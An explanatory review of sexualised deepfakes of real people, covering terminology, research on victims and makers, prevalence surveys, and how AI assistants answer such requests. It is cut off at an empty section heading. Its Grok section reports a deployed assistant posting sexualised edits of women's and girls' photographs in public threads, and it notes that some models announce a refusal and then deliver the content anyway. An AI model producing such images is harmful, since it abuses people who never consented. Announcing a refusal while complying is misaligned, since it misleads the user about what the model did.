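# Sexualised deepfakes of real people, and whether AI assistants should refuse or challenge the request

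## What the images are and what an assistant can do when asked for one

A sexualised deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, video or recording that shows a real, identifiable person in a sexual or intimate way without their consent. It usually begins with an ordinary photograph, such as a profile picture or a school portrait. Software then removes or changes the clothing, moves the face onto another body, or puts the person into a sexual pose. Women and girls appear in these images far more often than men. For several years, making one required specialised software. General AI assistants can now also make one from a photograph and a typed instruction, so the companies behind them have to decide how the assistant should answer such a request.

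Researchers have no agreed name for the images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) lists seven terms besides its own. NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery), as the paper uses it, covers both real photographs and synthetic images. NSII (non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery) and SNCEI (synthetic non-consensual explicit imagery) cover only synthetic images. "Intimate" is broader than "explicit", and some authors use their term only for making an image, while others include sharing it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) applies its term to making images, sharing them and threatening to do either. Figures from two studies may therefore cover different things.

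Most people know sexualised deepfakes as "deepfake pornography". Ding and colleagues report that activists object to this phrase because "pornography" implies consent that nobody gave. "Deepfake" alone is too broad, as *Traces of Abuse* (2026) also points out, because a faked speech by a politician is a deepfake too. Sexualised deepfakes are a form of image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Scholars adopted the term "image-based sexual abuse" to replace "revenge porn".

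### Other sexual images, and where the lines run

Sexualised deepfakes differ from other AI erotica because the real people they show have not consented. An adult who asks for a sexual picture of an invented person, or for an edited picture of themselves, exposes nobody else. Sciberras, in *From deepfakes to chatbots*, mentions OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would give its users access to erotica. A company can allow erotica and still forbid sexual images of real people who have not agreed to them.

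A search for nudity would miss some sexualised deepfakes. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied images that the assistant Grok made on the social network X, and counted edits that made clothing transparent or changed a pose as well as edits that removed clothes. Three annotators labelled 200 of the conversations. They agreed on most, but in some cases disagreed about whether an image was intimate, whether it showed a real person, and whether the person in the finished image was the one in the original photograph.

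Unlike leaking a photograph, making a deepfake doesn't require the abuser to get hold of a real nude or sexual picture, as Sciberras observes, because the sexual part is fabricated. People who have never taken an intimate photograph can therefore still be targeted.

Children cannot consent to sexual images of themselves, and the accepted term for such images is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Global CSAM Legislative Overview* (Kuo and Raidma, 2024) explains that "child pornography" fell out of favour because it suggests a legal industry with willing participants. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) counts both wholly synthetic pictures and altered photographs of real children as AI-made CSAM. A nudified picture of a fifteen-year-old classmate is therefore both a sexualised deepfake and CSAM.

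UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) classes sexualised images of synthetic children as CSAM, on the grounds that they normalise exploitation, feed demand and make it harder for police to find children who need help. Requesters sometimes argue that these images involve no real child, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues say they may still involve real victims. One widely used training set of five billion captioned images contained links to actual abuse material.

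Most countries outlaw child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but their laws cover AI-made images less consistently. The International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children (ICMEC) analysed legislation in 196 countries for the tenth edition of *Child Sexual Abuse Material* and found that 140 criminalise simple possession and only 10 have no law specific to CSAM. Those totals concern CSAM in general. According to UNICEF's comments in Global Issues' *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026), the law in many countries does not explicitly recognise AI-generated images as CSAM. In most places, a requester's pretext does not change whether an image is illegal, but some countries' laws may not cover a wholly synthetic one.

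### How production changed

Faked sexual pictures are older than computers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro trace them from caricatures through darkroom composites to commercial photo-editing software, all of which took labour or skill. Sexual deepfakes date from 2017, when Reddit users began putting the faces of famous women onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Their forum had more than 90,000 subscribers, and Reddit banned it in February 2018.

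The face-swapping programs of that period mostly relied on generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks are trained against each other. One produces a picture, the other classifies it as real or fake, and each round of feedback pushes the first towards more convincing output. Hobbyists needed considerable technical skill to run these programs, and the results were uneven. Ding and colleagues stress that even unconvincing images did serious harm. They also describe a 2019 undressing app that could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

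Ó Ciardha and colleagues call the open-source diffusion models that appeared in 2021 and 2022 a significant step-change. A diffusion model starts from random visual noise and removes it in small steps, each bringing the picture closer to the user's written description. It can do this because training on billions of captioned images has linked words to shapes, colours and textures. The same process can redraw part of an existing photograph and leave the rest unchanged. Users can also train a model further on a small set of pictures so that it reproduces one person.

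Many of these are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter the parameters outside the developer's control. The developer can include a safety filter but cannot stop users from switching it off. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 versions on public sharing sites that had been modified to make deepfakes, most of them sexual.

Nudification apps, sites and bots are built to make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked, and they have removed the need for technical skill. A user can upload a picture and have the result within minutes. These tools now form a commercial industry with its own advertising and forums.

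General assistants, the most recent of these tools, can edit an attached photograph from a one-sentence request. People use them for ordinary edits, such as removing a stranger from the background or trying out a haircut, but users soon began requesting abusive ones too. In late December 2025 Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images of women and girls on X. Nudification tools are built to comply with such requests, whereas a general assistant's editing ability has many legitimate uses, so someone has to decide which edits it should refuse.

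### From four steps to one

Fontana and colleagues divide the older way of making these images into four steps. The requester had to get a capable tool, get photographs of the target, generate the image in private, and then distribute it through a public channel. Each step took effort. The tool might require technical skill, the finished image had to be hosted somewhere online, and the requester could still decide not to publish the image after making it.

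The steps also involved different companies. Ding and colleagues map eleven categories of technology that support the abuse, including app stores, search engines, hosting services and payment processors. Any of these can make the abuse harder, but none controls the whole process, which is partly why shutting down one site or app so often leaves the rest working.

An assistant in a private chat window already makes these images easier to produce, but the user still has to publish them somewhere else. An assistant built into a social network removes that step. The photograph is often already on the network, the user makes the request in a public thread, and the assistant posts the image there as a public reply. A single request then creates the image, publishes it and targets the person depicted, who may come across it in the replies to their own post.

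On the one-step route, the assistant and its filters are the last chance to stop an image before publication, whereas on the four-step route a moderator or hosting company might still catch it after a tool had produced it and before an audience saw it. The same company also runs the model, the interface and the network, so it now holds most of the responsibility that used to be spread across several firms.

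### Three parties, two of them present

The person depicted takes no part in the conversation between the requester and the assistant, and usually does not know about it. Harm from an AI system's output to someone other than its user is called third-party harm, and it is difficult for assistants to handle because of how developers build them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and describes a "single-user assumption" throughout the technology. The paper uses "non-user" for someone who does not operate the assistant but is affected by its information, outputs or actions. The standard conversation format has one slot for human input, labelled "user", and gives non-users no way to object. Training rewards the model for responding well to whoever fills that slot.

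Many harmless requests also affect someone who is not part of the conversation. *TrustMI* (2026) uses the label "third-party stakes" for cases where a request has consequences for a specific other person and the assistant has only the user's account. Its examples include a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour and advice on what to say to a relative about a loan. The neighbour may well deserve the complaint, so an absent third party is a reason for care but does not by itself make a request wrong.

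Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of the harm fell on people who had not interacted with the system. Malicious use was the most frequent cause, present in 198 incidents. Impersonation is the misuse most similar to sexualised deepfakes. Fraudsters have faked executives' voices or faces to cheat their companies, and others have made people appear to say offensive things they never said. The proportions are only a rough guide, because public databases over-represent sensational cases such as deepfakes. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm fell on the direct user. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself, because its users benefit from it while bearing little of the risk.

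The depicted person's absence also means that the assistant cannot check consent. A requester can claim to be the person in the photograph, or to have their permission, and the assistant cannot verify either claim from the conversation. Fontana and colleagues had the same problem in their research. Of the 1,526 cases they confirmed, the requester claimed to be the person depicted in 57 and referred to somebody else in 1,469. They treated the second group as probably non-consensual, but acknowledged that some of the people depicted may have agreed and that some requesters in the first group may have been lying about who they were.

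### The assistant's options

Suppose a user attaches a photograph of a colleague and asks for a version without clothes. The assistant can comply, offer a harmless alternative, decline silently, decline with a reason, push back, or point the user to help, and one reply can combine several of these. The user's account can also lose some or all of its access. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed vocabulary for these responses, based on how 16 language models responded to harmful requests in text.

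Partial compliance still counts as compliance. In work on text assistants, it is a recognised middle course, which *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines as giving general information while withholding anything the user could act on. A photograph leaves less room for this, since a user who asked for nudity and received the colleague in a bikini still has a sexualised deepfake. Compliance depends on the output rather than the wording around it. Li and colleagues code responses on that basis because models sometimes announce a refusal and then deliver what the user wanted.

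A harmless alternative might be the same photograph with a new background, or a picture of an invented person in ordinary clothes. The assistant can propose the alternative or go ahead and make it. It can also substitute it without saying so, and the user may then think the assistant misunderstood the request.

A silent refusal gives no reason. In the simplest case, a separate filter blocks the request before the model responds, and the user sees only an error message. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reason an assistant can give for refusing: it lacks the ability, its rules forbid the task, or the act is wrong. The first puts the blame on the machine, the second on the company, and the third on the request.

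An assistant pushes back when it objects to the user's conduct rather than explaining its own. It might say that the colleague has not agreed to the picture and describe what it could do to her. Pushback can overlap with an ethical refusal, since "I can't make this because it would violate her privacy" does a little of both. Li and colleagues label a reply "negative stance" if it explicitly presents the request or the intention behind it as wrong, which is close to the distinction made here.

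An assistant can refer a user to help, such as a service for people worried about their own sexual behaviour. In the same study, one model refused a test request for child abuse material and gave the details of a confidential helpline. For a user who turns out to be the target of such an image, help would mean a service that gets pictures taken down.

The company, rather than the model, normally restricts a user's account. Staff or automated systems can remove access to the image tools, suspend the user or close the account, with or without telling the user why. Unlike a refusal, a restriction also affects the user's later requests.

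## Interviews with people depicted and with people who made the images

*‘It’s Torture for the Soul’* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) was the largest interview study of image-based sexual abuse at the time, but it predates today's image generators. Between November 2017 and July 2018, the researchers interviewed 75 people who had experienced any form of such abuse, 25 each in the UK, Australia and New Zealand. They recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, Twitter, word of mouth and, in a few cases, support organisations. Of the 75, 89% were women and 68% were under 30. Most described someone sharing real photographs or videos of them. Only "a very small number" said that someone had digitally altered a picture to make it nude or sexual.

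McGlynn and colleagues describe five kinds of harm. "Social rupture" is a break that divides a person's life into before and after. One woman changed her hair colour and put on weight so that people would not recognise her. "Constancy" is the lack of an end, since an image can stay online for good and each new viewer repeats the abuse. "Existential threat" is the fear that the image could surface at any moment, which another woman felt whenever an email arrived. "Isolation" is withdrawal from friends, family and the internet, often after other people had blamed the victim. "Constrained liberty" is limiting what one does to feel safe. One mother put extra layers of clothing on herself and her daughters before going out. Many interviewees, though not all, described devastation on this scale.

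Neither the form of the abuse nor the victim's relationship to the abuser determined how bad the harm was. The sample included too few altered images to show that a fake does as much damage as a real photograph. But a convincing fake, like a real photograph, can stay online, resurface and drive someone off social media.

Interviews like these record what people believe an experience did to them. They cannot be used to estimate how often the harm occurs, because people who answer an advertisement about abuse are not a representative sample of those who suffer it. The effects of image-based abuse are also hard to isolate, because just under a third of the interviewees experienced it alongside domestic abuse, which is itself harmful.

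Clinical evidence about deepfakes is even scarcer. McGlynn and colleagues discuss an earlier study of 18 survivors of "revenge porn" in the US and Canada, which found post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety, depression and suicidality. They accept that diagnoses help prove the harm and justify funding for support, but argue that a list of symptoms leaves out the practical and social losses.

Jose and Mathew (2025) extend the clinical account to AI-made images in *Addressing the psychiatric implications of AI-enabled non-consensual sexual imagery*, a short letter in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. Both work at a business school in Bengaluru. They associate the images with the same conditions and argue that each reappearance of a picture can revive the trauma. In many Asian countries, they add, honour norms, stigma and police inaction discourage victims from seeking help. They want clinicians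 to ask young patients with anxiety or depression about digital sexual abuse. The letter includes no patients or new data, so it does not measure the harm. For the effects on identity and relationships, it cites McGlynn and colleagues, whose interviewees were mostly describing real images.

### Harms that need an audience

For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed 15 adults in Australia who had experienced sexualised deepfake abuse and 10 who had committed it. The interviews took place by audio call in June 2024. A recruitment company invited the participants from its research database. Eleven of the 15 victims were women, and eight of the 10 perpetrators were men. The sample is small and unrepresentative. The Australian government was debating a bill against sharing such images at the time, which may have made some people less willing to talk.

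All ten makers had also shared their images, most often by direct message to the victim, the victim's friends and relatives, or the makers' own friends. One man altered sexual images of a former partner, who was also his employee, and sent them to workplace chat groups and to a group that included her adult daughter. A woman was at work when messages began arriving about an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. The account mixed her own pictures with images of her face on another woman's naked body. None of the victims Flynn and colleagues quote lost a job, but one maker considered posting images of his ex-partner on pornography sites to damage her career.

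Four of the 15 victims described extortion. One had a friendly, non-sexual video call with a woman she had met on Facebook. Afterwards, the victim received sexualised deepfakes of herself and a threat to send them to her Facebook friends unless she paid. A man in a similar position refused to pay, and at least one of his friends received the picture. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that nudification tools are also frequently involved in the sexual extortion of children and young people.

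The threat of a deepfake can work before any image exists. Eight of the 15 said someone had threatened to make one. One woman's friend told her he could fake naked photographs of her, send them to others and say she had sent them to him. Saying an image is fake may not help much. In a Reddit thread about a man who had repeatedly paid extortionists over deepfake videos, some commenters suspected the videos were real and AI was his cover story.

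In schools, the people who see the images are often people the victim sees every day. Since 2023, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported students using AI to make sexual images of classmates (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, *It Takes a Forum*, 2026). For Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, researchers interviewed 52 people, including teachers, police, platform staff, legislators and victims, and read documents from four US school districts. They found that schools were generally not discussing nudification apps with students, and that some had mishandled incidents. Because victims were only one of several groups interviewed, the study is better evidence of how institutions respond than of how the images affect children.

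Victims who seek help often get little. Three of the people Flynn and colleagues interviewed went to the police, who took no action. Officers advised one to change her phone number and told another to delete the photo. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025) examines what happens when victims report an image to the site that hosts it. It draws on interviews with 13 victims of intimate-image abuse in general, who found the process hostile, opaque and ineffective.

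### Harms from knowing that the image exists

Every maker in the Australian study had shared images, so the study reveals little about images that people make and keep to themselves. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) comes closer to those cases. Le and Döring used keyword searches to find 134 opening posts on Reddit, written between 2017 and 2025, that described specific incidents. Bystanders wrote 61 of them, victims 43 and makers 30. The researchers chose seven threads for close reading, favouring those with many replies, and analysed 269 comments. They did not screen out invented posts, and their search could not find deleted ones, so the accounts help show the range of experiences but not how common each one is.

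One woman noticed repeated visits to nudification sites on her partner's computer and discovered that he had been making sexual images of her. She was distressed because he had made them in secret. She described shock, betrayal and physical distress, and could not decide whether to leave him. Some commenters defended the man, arguing that the two were already intimate.

Some makers meant to keep their images private, but other people found them. In 54 of the posts, a bystander identified a current or former partner as the maker. One woman found sexual deepfakes of her partner's exes, his acquaintances and a mutual friend while using the couple's shared laptop. She then had to decide whether to tell the women depicted, who would be hurt by the news but could do nothing about the images without it. A man who opened a folder on his brother's computer recognised women from their social circle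 and worried that his own girlfriend might be among them. Bystanders could post only about images that had been found, so these cases cannot show how often private images stay private.

People who know about an image of themselves also fear that it will spread. One of the people McGlynn and colleagues interviewed checked his phone so often that his work suffered. Another took an overdose after someone threatened to share sexual images of her, and still did not know whether the person would do it. A maker's promise never to share an image removes this fear only if the person depicted believes it, and it does not ease the sense of betrayal.

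Sciberras interviewed people aged 16 to 24, mostly women and gender-diverse people, and found that the mere possibility of someone making a deepfake of them made them feel less safe online and less able to enjoy being there. She does not say how many people she interviewed, and her questions also covered romantic chatbots.

Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue that sexual images of children do harm as soon as someone creates them, while other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. The Reddit accounts are hard to reconcile with the second part of that claim, since the woman who found her partner's images was distressed by them even though she did not say he had shared them.

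People who never learn that an image exists cannot describe its effect on them. *Did They Consent to That?* (2024) notes that victims may not know that anyone has created or shared such content, which makes image-based abuse hard to count. If the person depicted never finds out and only the maker sees the image, interviews cannot answer the ethical question of whether it wrongs that person.

### Why makers say they did it

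Flynn and colleagues identify four motives: money, curiosity, a wish to cause harm, and approval from peers. Only victims mentioned money, and only makers mentioned curiosity. Sexual gratification is not among the four, yet Le and Döring judged it the primary motive in five of their seven threads, often when the maker described having a problem with pornography. The samples probably explain much of the difference. Every maker in the Australian study had shared images, and sharing is a way to seek status or revenge. Someone who makes images for private use may find it easier to say so on an anonymous forum than to a researcher.

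Curiosity was especially common among makers over 35, who had grown up without such tools. One described a "little God like buzz" at being able to create an image. Another was surprised by how easy it was and found that "quite scary". But curiosity was rarely the only motive, and it does not explain why makers shared the images.

Several men made deepfakes to amuse their friends. One made pictures and videos for stag parties that showed male friends in sexual acts with other men, and had some printed on T-shirts. Another chose a friend whom the group already teased for "acting a bit gay". A third had also shared real sexual pictures of women. His friends treated those as trophies, but they admired the skill in his deepfakes and asked how he had made them. Seven of the ten makers had also committed image-based abuse with real images.

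Makers who wanted to cause harm targeted ex-partners, and victims described the same behaviour from men whose romantic interest they had not returned. One man impersonated his ex-boyfriend on three dating apps and put fake sexual images in private folders there, because the ex had cheated on him and "deserved this". The man who sent images to workplace groups already knew that they might do harm, so telling him would have added nothing. He described himself as "out of control" with anger and was later surprised by what he had done, so a refusal that delayed him might have achieved more than an argument. Warning extortionists about the harm would also add nothing, because they rely on it.

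One Reddit poster said that he was addicted to making sexual images of his friends and had given up ordinary pornography in favour of these images. Many commenters asked which tool he used, and some gave instructions. Another poster had made images of a woman he liked after she rejected him, then deleted them without showing anyone. He felt so guilty that he thought about suicide, and commenters comforted him and encouraged him to change. He already condemned what he had done, so a lecture could have made his state worse, whereas a referral to professional help might have been useful.

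### How makers excuse themselves

Flynn and colleagues use "techniques of neutralization", a theory that the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described in 1957, to explain how the makers justified their actions to themselves. In this theory, people accept a rule in general but find reasons why it does not apply to them. They may deny responsibility, deny that anyone was hurt, blame the victim, attack their critics or appeal to a higher loyalty, such as to their friends.

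Makers commonly denied that they had caused harm. One man agreed that a deepfake could compromise somebody but said that in his case "it was fine". Another thought harm depended on intent, so a malicious image was harmful but an obvious joke was not. Makers in a survey covered by PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* also excused their images as jokes. The man who had targeted his former employee called his images "art". Some makers also partly blamed the technology for making the images so easy to create.

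Victims sometimes played down the harm. One described her images as "a very stupid joke that went too far", and others compared their experience with physical violence and wondered whether it counted. Flynn and colleagues suggest this may be a way of coping. If so, a maker who hears no complaint could wrongly conclude that he did no harm.

Many of these makers already believe deepfakes are harmful but make an exception for their own. An assistant would address that excuse more directly by naming the person depicted and describing what the image could do to her than by saying that deepfakes are harmful. This is an inference from the makers' explanations, since none of these studies tested a challenge on them. Younger makers may be more open to being challenged. In PBS's *How AI is being used to create explicit deepfake images*, a researcher from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, said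 that most children recognise the behaviour as harmful and that this gives adults something to build on. Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a policy brief based on the schools research, recommends prioritising behavioural interventions over punishment for students who make such images.

The makers' friends seldom objected. The man whose friends admired his skill remembered that nobody had said "don't send that". In another case, up to 20 members of an online group were editing and circulating pictures from the OnlyFans account of one member's ex-girlfriend. A couple of them raised concerns, but the others decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself, and carried on.

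## Surveys of how common it is and what the public thinks

In recent surveys, 6% of young Americans and 7% of people in England and Wales said that someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. Between 2.6% and 6.1% of adults, depending on the country, admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share one. All of these figures are self-reported, and victims may never discover the images, while makers have good reason to hide them.

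### Children and young people

For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 across the United States in September and October 2024. It recruited the under-18s through their parents or carers. Only 41% of respondents had heard the term "deepfake nudes", so Thorn explained it before asking about their experiences. It then asked respondents whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you". Overall, 6% said yes, and the rate was the same among under-18s.

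More of them knew somebody affected. In Thorn's survey, 13% personally knew someone who had been a target before turning 18, and 7% knew someone who, as a minor, had made a deepfake nude of another minor. Only 2% of respondents, 24 people, said they had made one of somebody else. The gap between 7% and 2% doesn't prove that makers lied, because a whole year group may know about the same maker.

UNICEF (2026) reports on a study of 11 countries, carried out with INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. At least 1.2 million children across those countries said that someone had turned their pictures into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, that was one child in 25 (4%). This rate is arguably more alarming than Thorn's 6%, because it covers a single year rather than a respondent's whole life, but it applies only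 to the worst-affected countries.

### Adults

The consultancy Crest Advisory produced the main British figures for the police's chief scientific adviser. Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025 for *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*. Paul, who covered the results for the broadcaster LBC, reported that 7% had appeared in a sexual deepfake, which would be about 120 people.

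The survey's figures for people who make deepfakes come from far fewer respondents. According to NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), the police chiefs' announcement of the results, 5% of respondents had made a deepfake of any kind. Of those, 34% had made a sexual one of someone they knew and 14% had made one of a stranger. That is roughly 29 and 12 people, together at most 2.4% of the sample.

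Desroches and colleagues also report that 14% had seen a sexual deepfake of someone they knew. That percentage is based only on the two-thirds of the sample who had seen, or might have seen, a deepfake of some kind. In evidence to the regulator Ofcom, Crest Advisory gives the number as 160 people, which is 9% of the full sample.

Rebecca Umbach and colleagues published a larger survey in 2026, covering 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US. According to PsyPost, they asked respondents how many times since turning 18 they had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual ..." of another adult without permission. They asked similar questions about making such images and threatening people with them. Overall, 3.2% had done at least one of these things with AI-made images, with rates of 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. Another 1.4% had done so with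 images altered without AI. Among those who had made such an image, 22% said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation.

The two British rates, 6.1% and at most 2.4%, are further apart than I would expect from chance alone.

 

The results differ partly because Umbach and colleagues included sharing and threats. Crest also began by asking about "deepfakes" in general, and someone who had used a nudification app on a holiday photograph might not consider the result a deepfake.

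Döring and Le (2026), who also ran the Reddit study, cite an earlier ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues (2024) in which 2.2% of adults reported being victims. It took place in mid-2023 and had more than 16,000 respondents. The newer figures of 6% and 7% don't show that the abuse tripled in two years, because the questions were too different. The 2023 figure covered only deepfake videos, not nudified photographs.

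The American figures for perpetrators show even less sign of growth. In 2023, 2.6% of US respondents admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake video. The newer survey also counted still images, but the figure was again 2.6%. The tools became much easier to use between the two surveys, so either few additional people used them for this purpose, or fewer of those who did were willing to admit it.

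### Why the true rates could be higher or lower

Surveys miss victims who do not know about the images and, as Thorn acknowledges, those who are not ready to talk about them. People who make the images may also keep quiet out of shame or fear of prosecution, even in an anonymous questionnaire.

Police records would miss far more cases. Only 4% of people who reported intimate image abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, had also gone to the police, according to data cited by the NPCC. Young people overestimate how readily they would seek help. In Thorn's survey, 53% of those who had not been targeted expected that they would tell the police, but only 21% of the 82 victims had done so.

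Other errors push the estimates up. When an experience is rare, a few careless or joking answers can make up much of the total. If 3% of people were victims and 4% of the rest ticked "yes" by mistake, a survey would report about 7%. One British result gives some reason to suspect such errors. Paul reports that 51% of the people who said they had appeared in a sexual deepfake had told the police, which is hard to reconcile with the helpline's figure of 4%, even allowing for the different groups.

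Thorn found that 10% of boys aged 13 and 14 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, compared with 4% of girls that age. The figure for boys represents only about 15 people, and Thorn wants more research into it. Men in the ten-country survey were also about twice as likely as women to say someone had made a deepfake video of them. These results are puzzling because 74% of the young people in Thorn's survey who had made deepfakes had depicted girls or women.

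People can only report deepfakes they know about, which might explain some of this. An extortionist has to tell the victim that a deepfake exists, but a man who makes one of a colleague for his own use does not. If men are more often extorted and women are more often depicted in secret, surveys would miss more of the women. None of these surveys can test that explanation.

### What people find acceptable

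Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, tested which features of a deepfake people object to. They recruited 315 US adults through a paid survey site and asked them to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The scenarios varied in who made the video (an intimate partner or a stranger), what it showed the respondent doing (performing a sexual act, saying something or playing a sport) and why it was made (for harm, entertainment or sexual pleasure).

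Those options combine into 18 scenarios. Each respondent read three, chosen at random, and rated five acts in each from "totally unacceptable" to "totally acceptable": making the video, sharing it privately, posting it publicly, passing it on, and searching for it after hearing it existed.

Most respondents objected to making or sharing almost any such video. In the median scenario, about 90% called making it unacceptable and 94% objected to sharing it, but only 53% objected to searching for it. Sexual content made every act less acceptable. The odds of a more favourable rating for making a video were about 13 times higher if it showed a sport rather than a sexual act.

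Respondents were more lenient towards a partner than a stranger, but only if the partner meant no harm. Even so, 82% rejected the least objectionable sexual scenario, in which a partner made the video for sexual pleasure. By comparison, 32% objected when a partner made a video, for entertainment, of the respondent playing a sport. Respondents found making a video more acceptable when the motive was sexual rather than harmful, but this made no clear difference to how they judged sharing it.

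Some respondents objected only to sharing. One accepted a partner's video "as long as it doesn't get shared", while another objected to the video being made because "my body and how it looks belongs to me". Of 154 people who read about a partner making a sexual deepfake, 116 found it totally acceptable for couples to make real intimate images with consent, but none found the non-consensual deepfake totally acceptable.

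Because respondents imagined themselves as the target, the study measures what people would accept being done to them. They may be more forgiving about images of somebody else. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, come closer to testing this. They presented scenarios to 7,231 adults in the same three countries that Umbach and colleagues surveyed. These respondents also condemned the practice and judged images for personal use less harshly than images for distribution. They considered deepfakes of intimate partners worse than deepfakes of celebrities. This is compatible with the leniency towards partners that Brigham and colleagues found, because Brigham's study varied who made the image, while Henry's varied whom it showed.

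Viewing sexual deepfakes is also more widely tolerated, and far more common, than making or sharing them. PsyPost reports that 18% of adults in the three-country survey had deliberately viewed them (29% of men and 8% of women). Men more often said the images amused or aroused them, while women more often felt empathy for the person depicted or disgust at the maker.

The British results look more permissive. Desroches and colleagues found that about a quarter of people either accepted making, viewing, sharing or selling non-consensual sexual deepfakes or felt neutral about it. News coverage overstated this by reporting that a quarter saw nothing wrong, which counted neutral people as approving. In one scenario, someone makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells them about it, and shares it with others after an argument. The NPCC reports that 13% thought this should be legally and morally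 acceptable and another 9% were neutral. Acceptance was more common among men under 45, people who watched pornography and people with misogynistic views.

Yet 92% of the same sample agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, so many of those who were neutral or accepting must have seen some harm but not thought it serious enough to condemn. Most respondents ranked having a phone stolen as more harmful. An assistant that challenges such a request might therefore need to explain how serious the harm can be.

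In Thorn's survey, 84% of the young people said deepfake nudes harm the person shown, 9% disagreed and 7% said it depended. Thorn asked those who disagreed or said it depended what would make them more likely to see harm. The most common answer, chosen by 40%, was viewers believing the image was real, while 33% chose the image being impossible to remove from the internet for good and 32% were not sure. These answers are people's guesses about their own reactions, and Thorn did not test whether showing them a warning would change their minds.

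### Whether an AI tool should refuse

The attitudes above concern what people should do, and bear only indirectly on what an AI tool should do when asked for such an image. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports a more general poll, in which 84% of Americans thought individuals should be protected from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. That result covers deepfakes of every kind, from fake advertisements to sexual videos, and doesn't show who respondents thought should provide the protection. They could have had in mind a law against sharing, a duty on social networks to remove the images, or an assistant that declines to make them.

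The ratings that Brigham and colleagues collected are more useful here because they separate making an image, which is the assistant's role, from sharing it. If 82% of people reject a video even when a partner makes it for private pleasure, most would probably want an assistant to refuse a stranger's request. But a person can disapprove of an act and still dislike software that polices its users, or can think private image-making should stay legal while expecting companies not to help with it. Pollsters would have to ask about refusal separately, and include the case in which the user says the person in the photograph has agreed.

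## Observation of one deployed assistant: Grok on X

Grok answers many requests in public threads, so researchers can count the images it makes instead of asking people what they remember or will admit. The sexualised share of those images was 65% in one estimate from January 2026, at least 41% in another, and 3% in a study of February and March. The researchers counted different things, so these figures do not show that the company's restrictions nearly ended the abuse.

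### From dozens of requests to millions of images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and owns X, and his company SpaceX now owns xAI. In May 2025 Kolin Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, noticed X users replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress them. Grok rejected requests for full nudity but posted pictures of the women in underwear or swimwear in the same thread, as Laura Newcombe reported for Gizmodo. Dozens of users appeared to be doing this. After the news site 404 Media covered the story, Grok began to answer such requests with "I can't help with that", according to Digital Camera World.

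That did not last. In August xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website, and requests to undress people on X grew throughout December, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research organisation AI Forensics. On 29 December X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, The Independent reports. Erika Hilton, a Brazilian lawmaker who reported Grok and X to prosecutors, complained that users could alter any photo published on the network, according to Fortune (2026).

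On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, dates the surge from that post. Between then and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days. The editing feature and Musk's post came two days apart, so their effects cannot be separated using these totals.

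On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January (8 January according to the New York Times), X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and almost all of them afterwards. AI Forensics objects that X was charging for the ability to commit the abuse instead of removing it.

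The second restriction, on 14 January, was about content. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked altered images of real people in revealing clothing everywhere, but blocked wholly generated images of that kind only where they were illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images with some other close-fitting clothes. The restriction also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

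### What Grok still did after January

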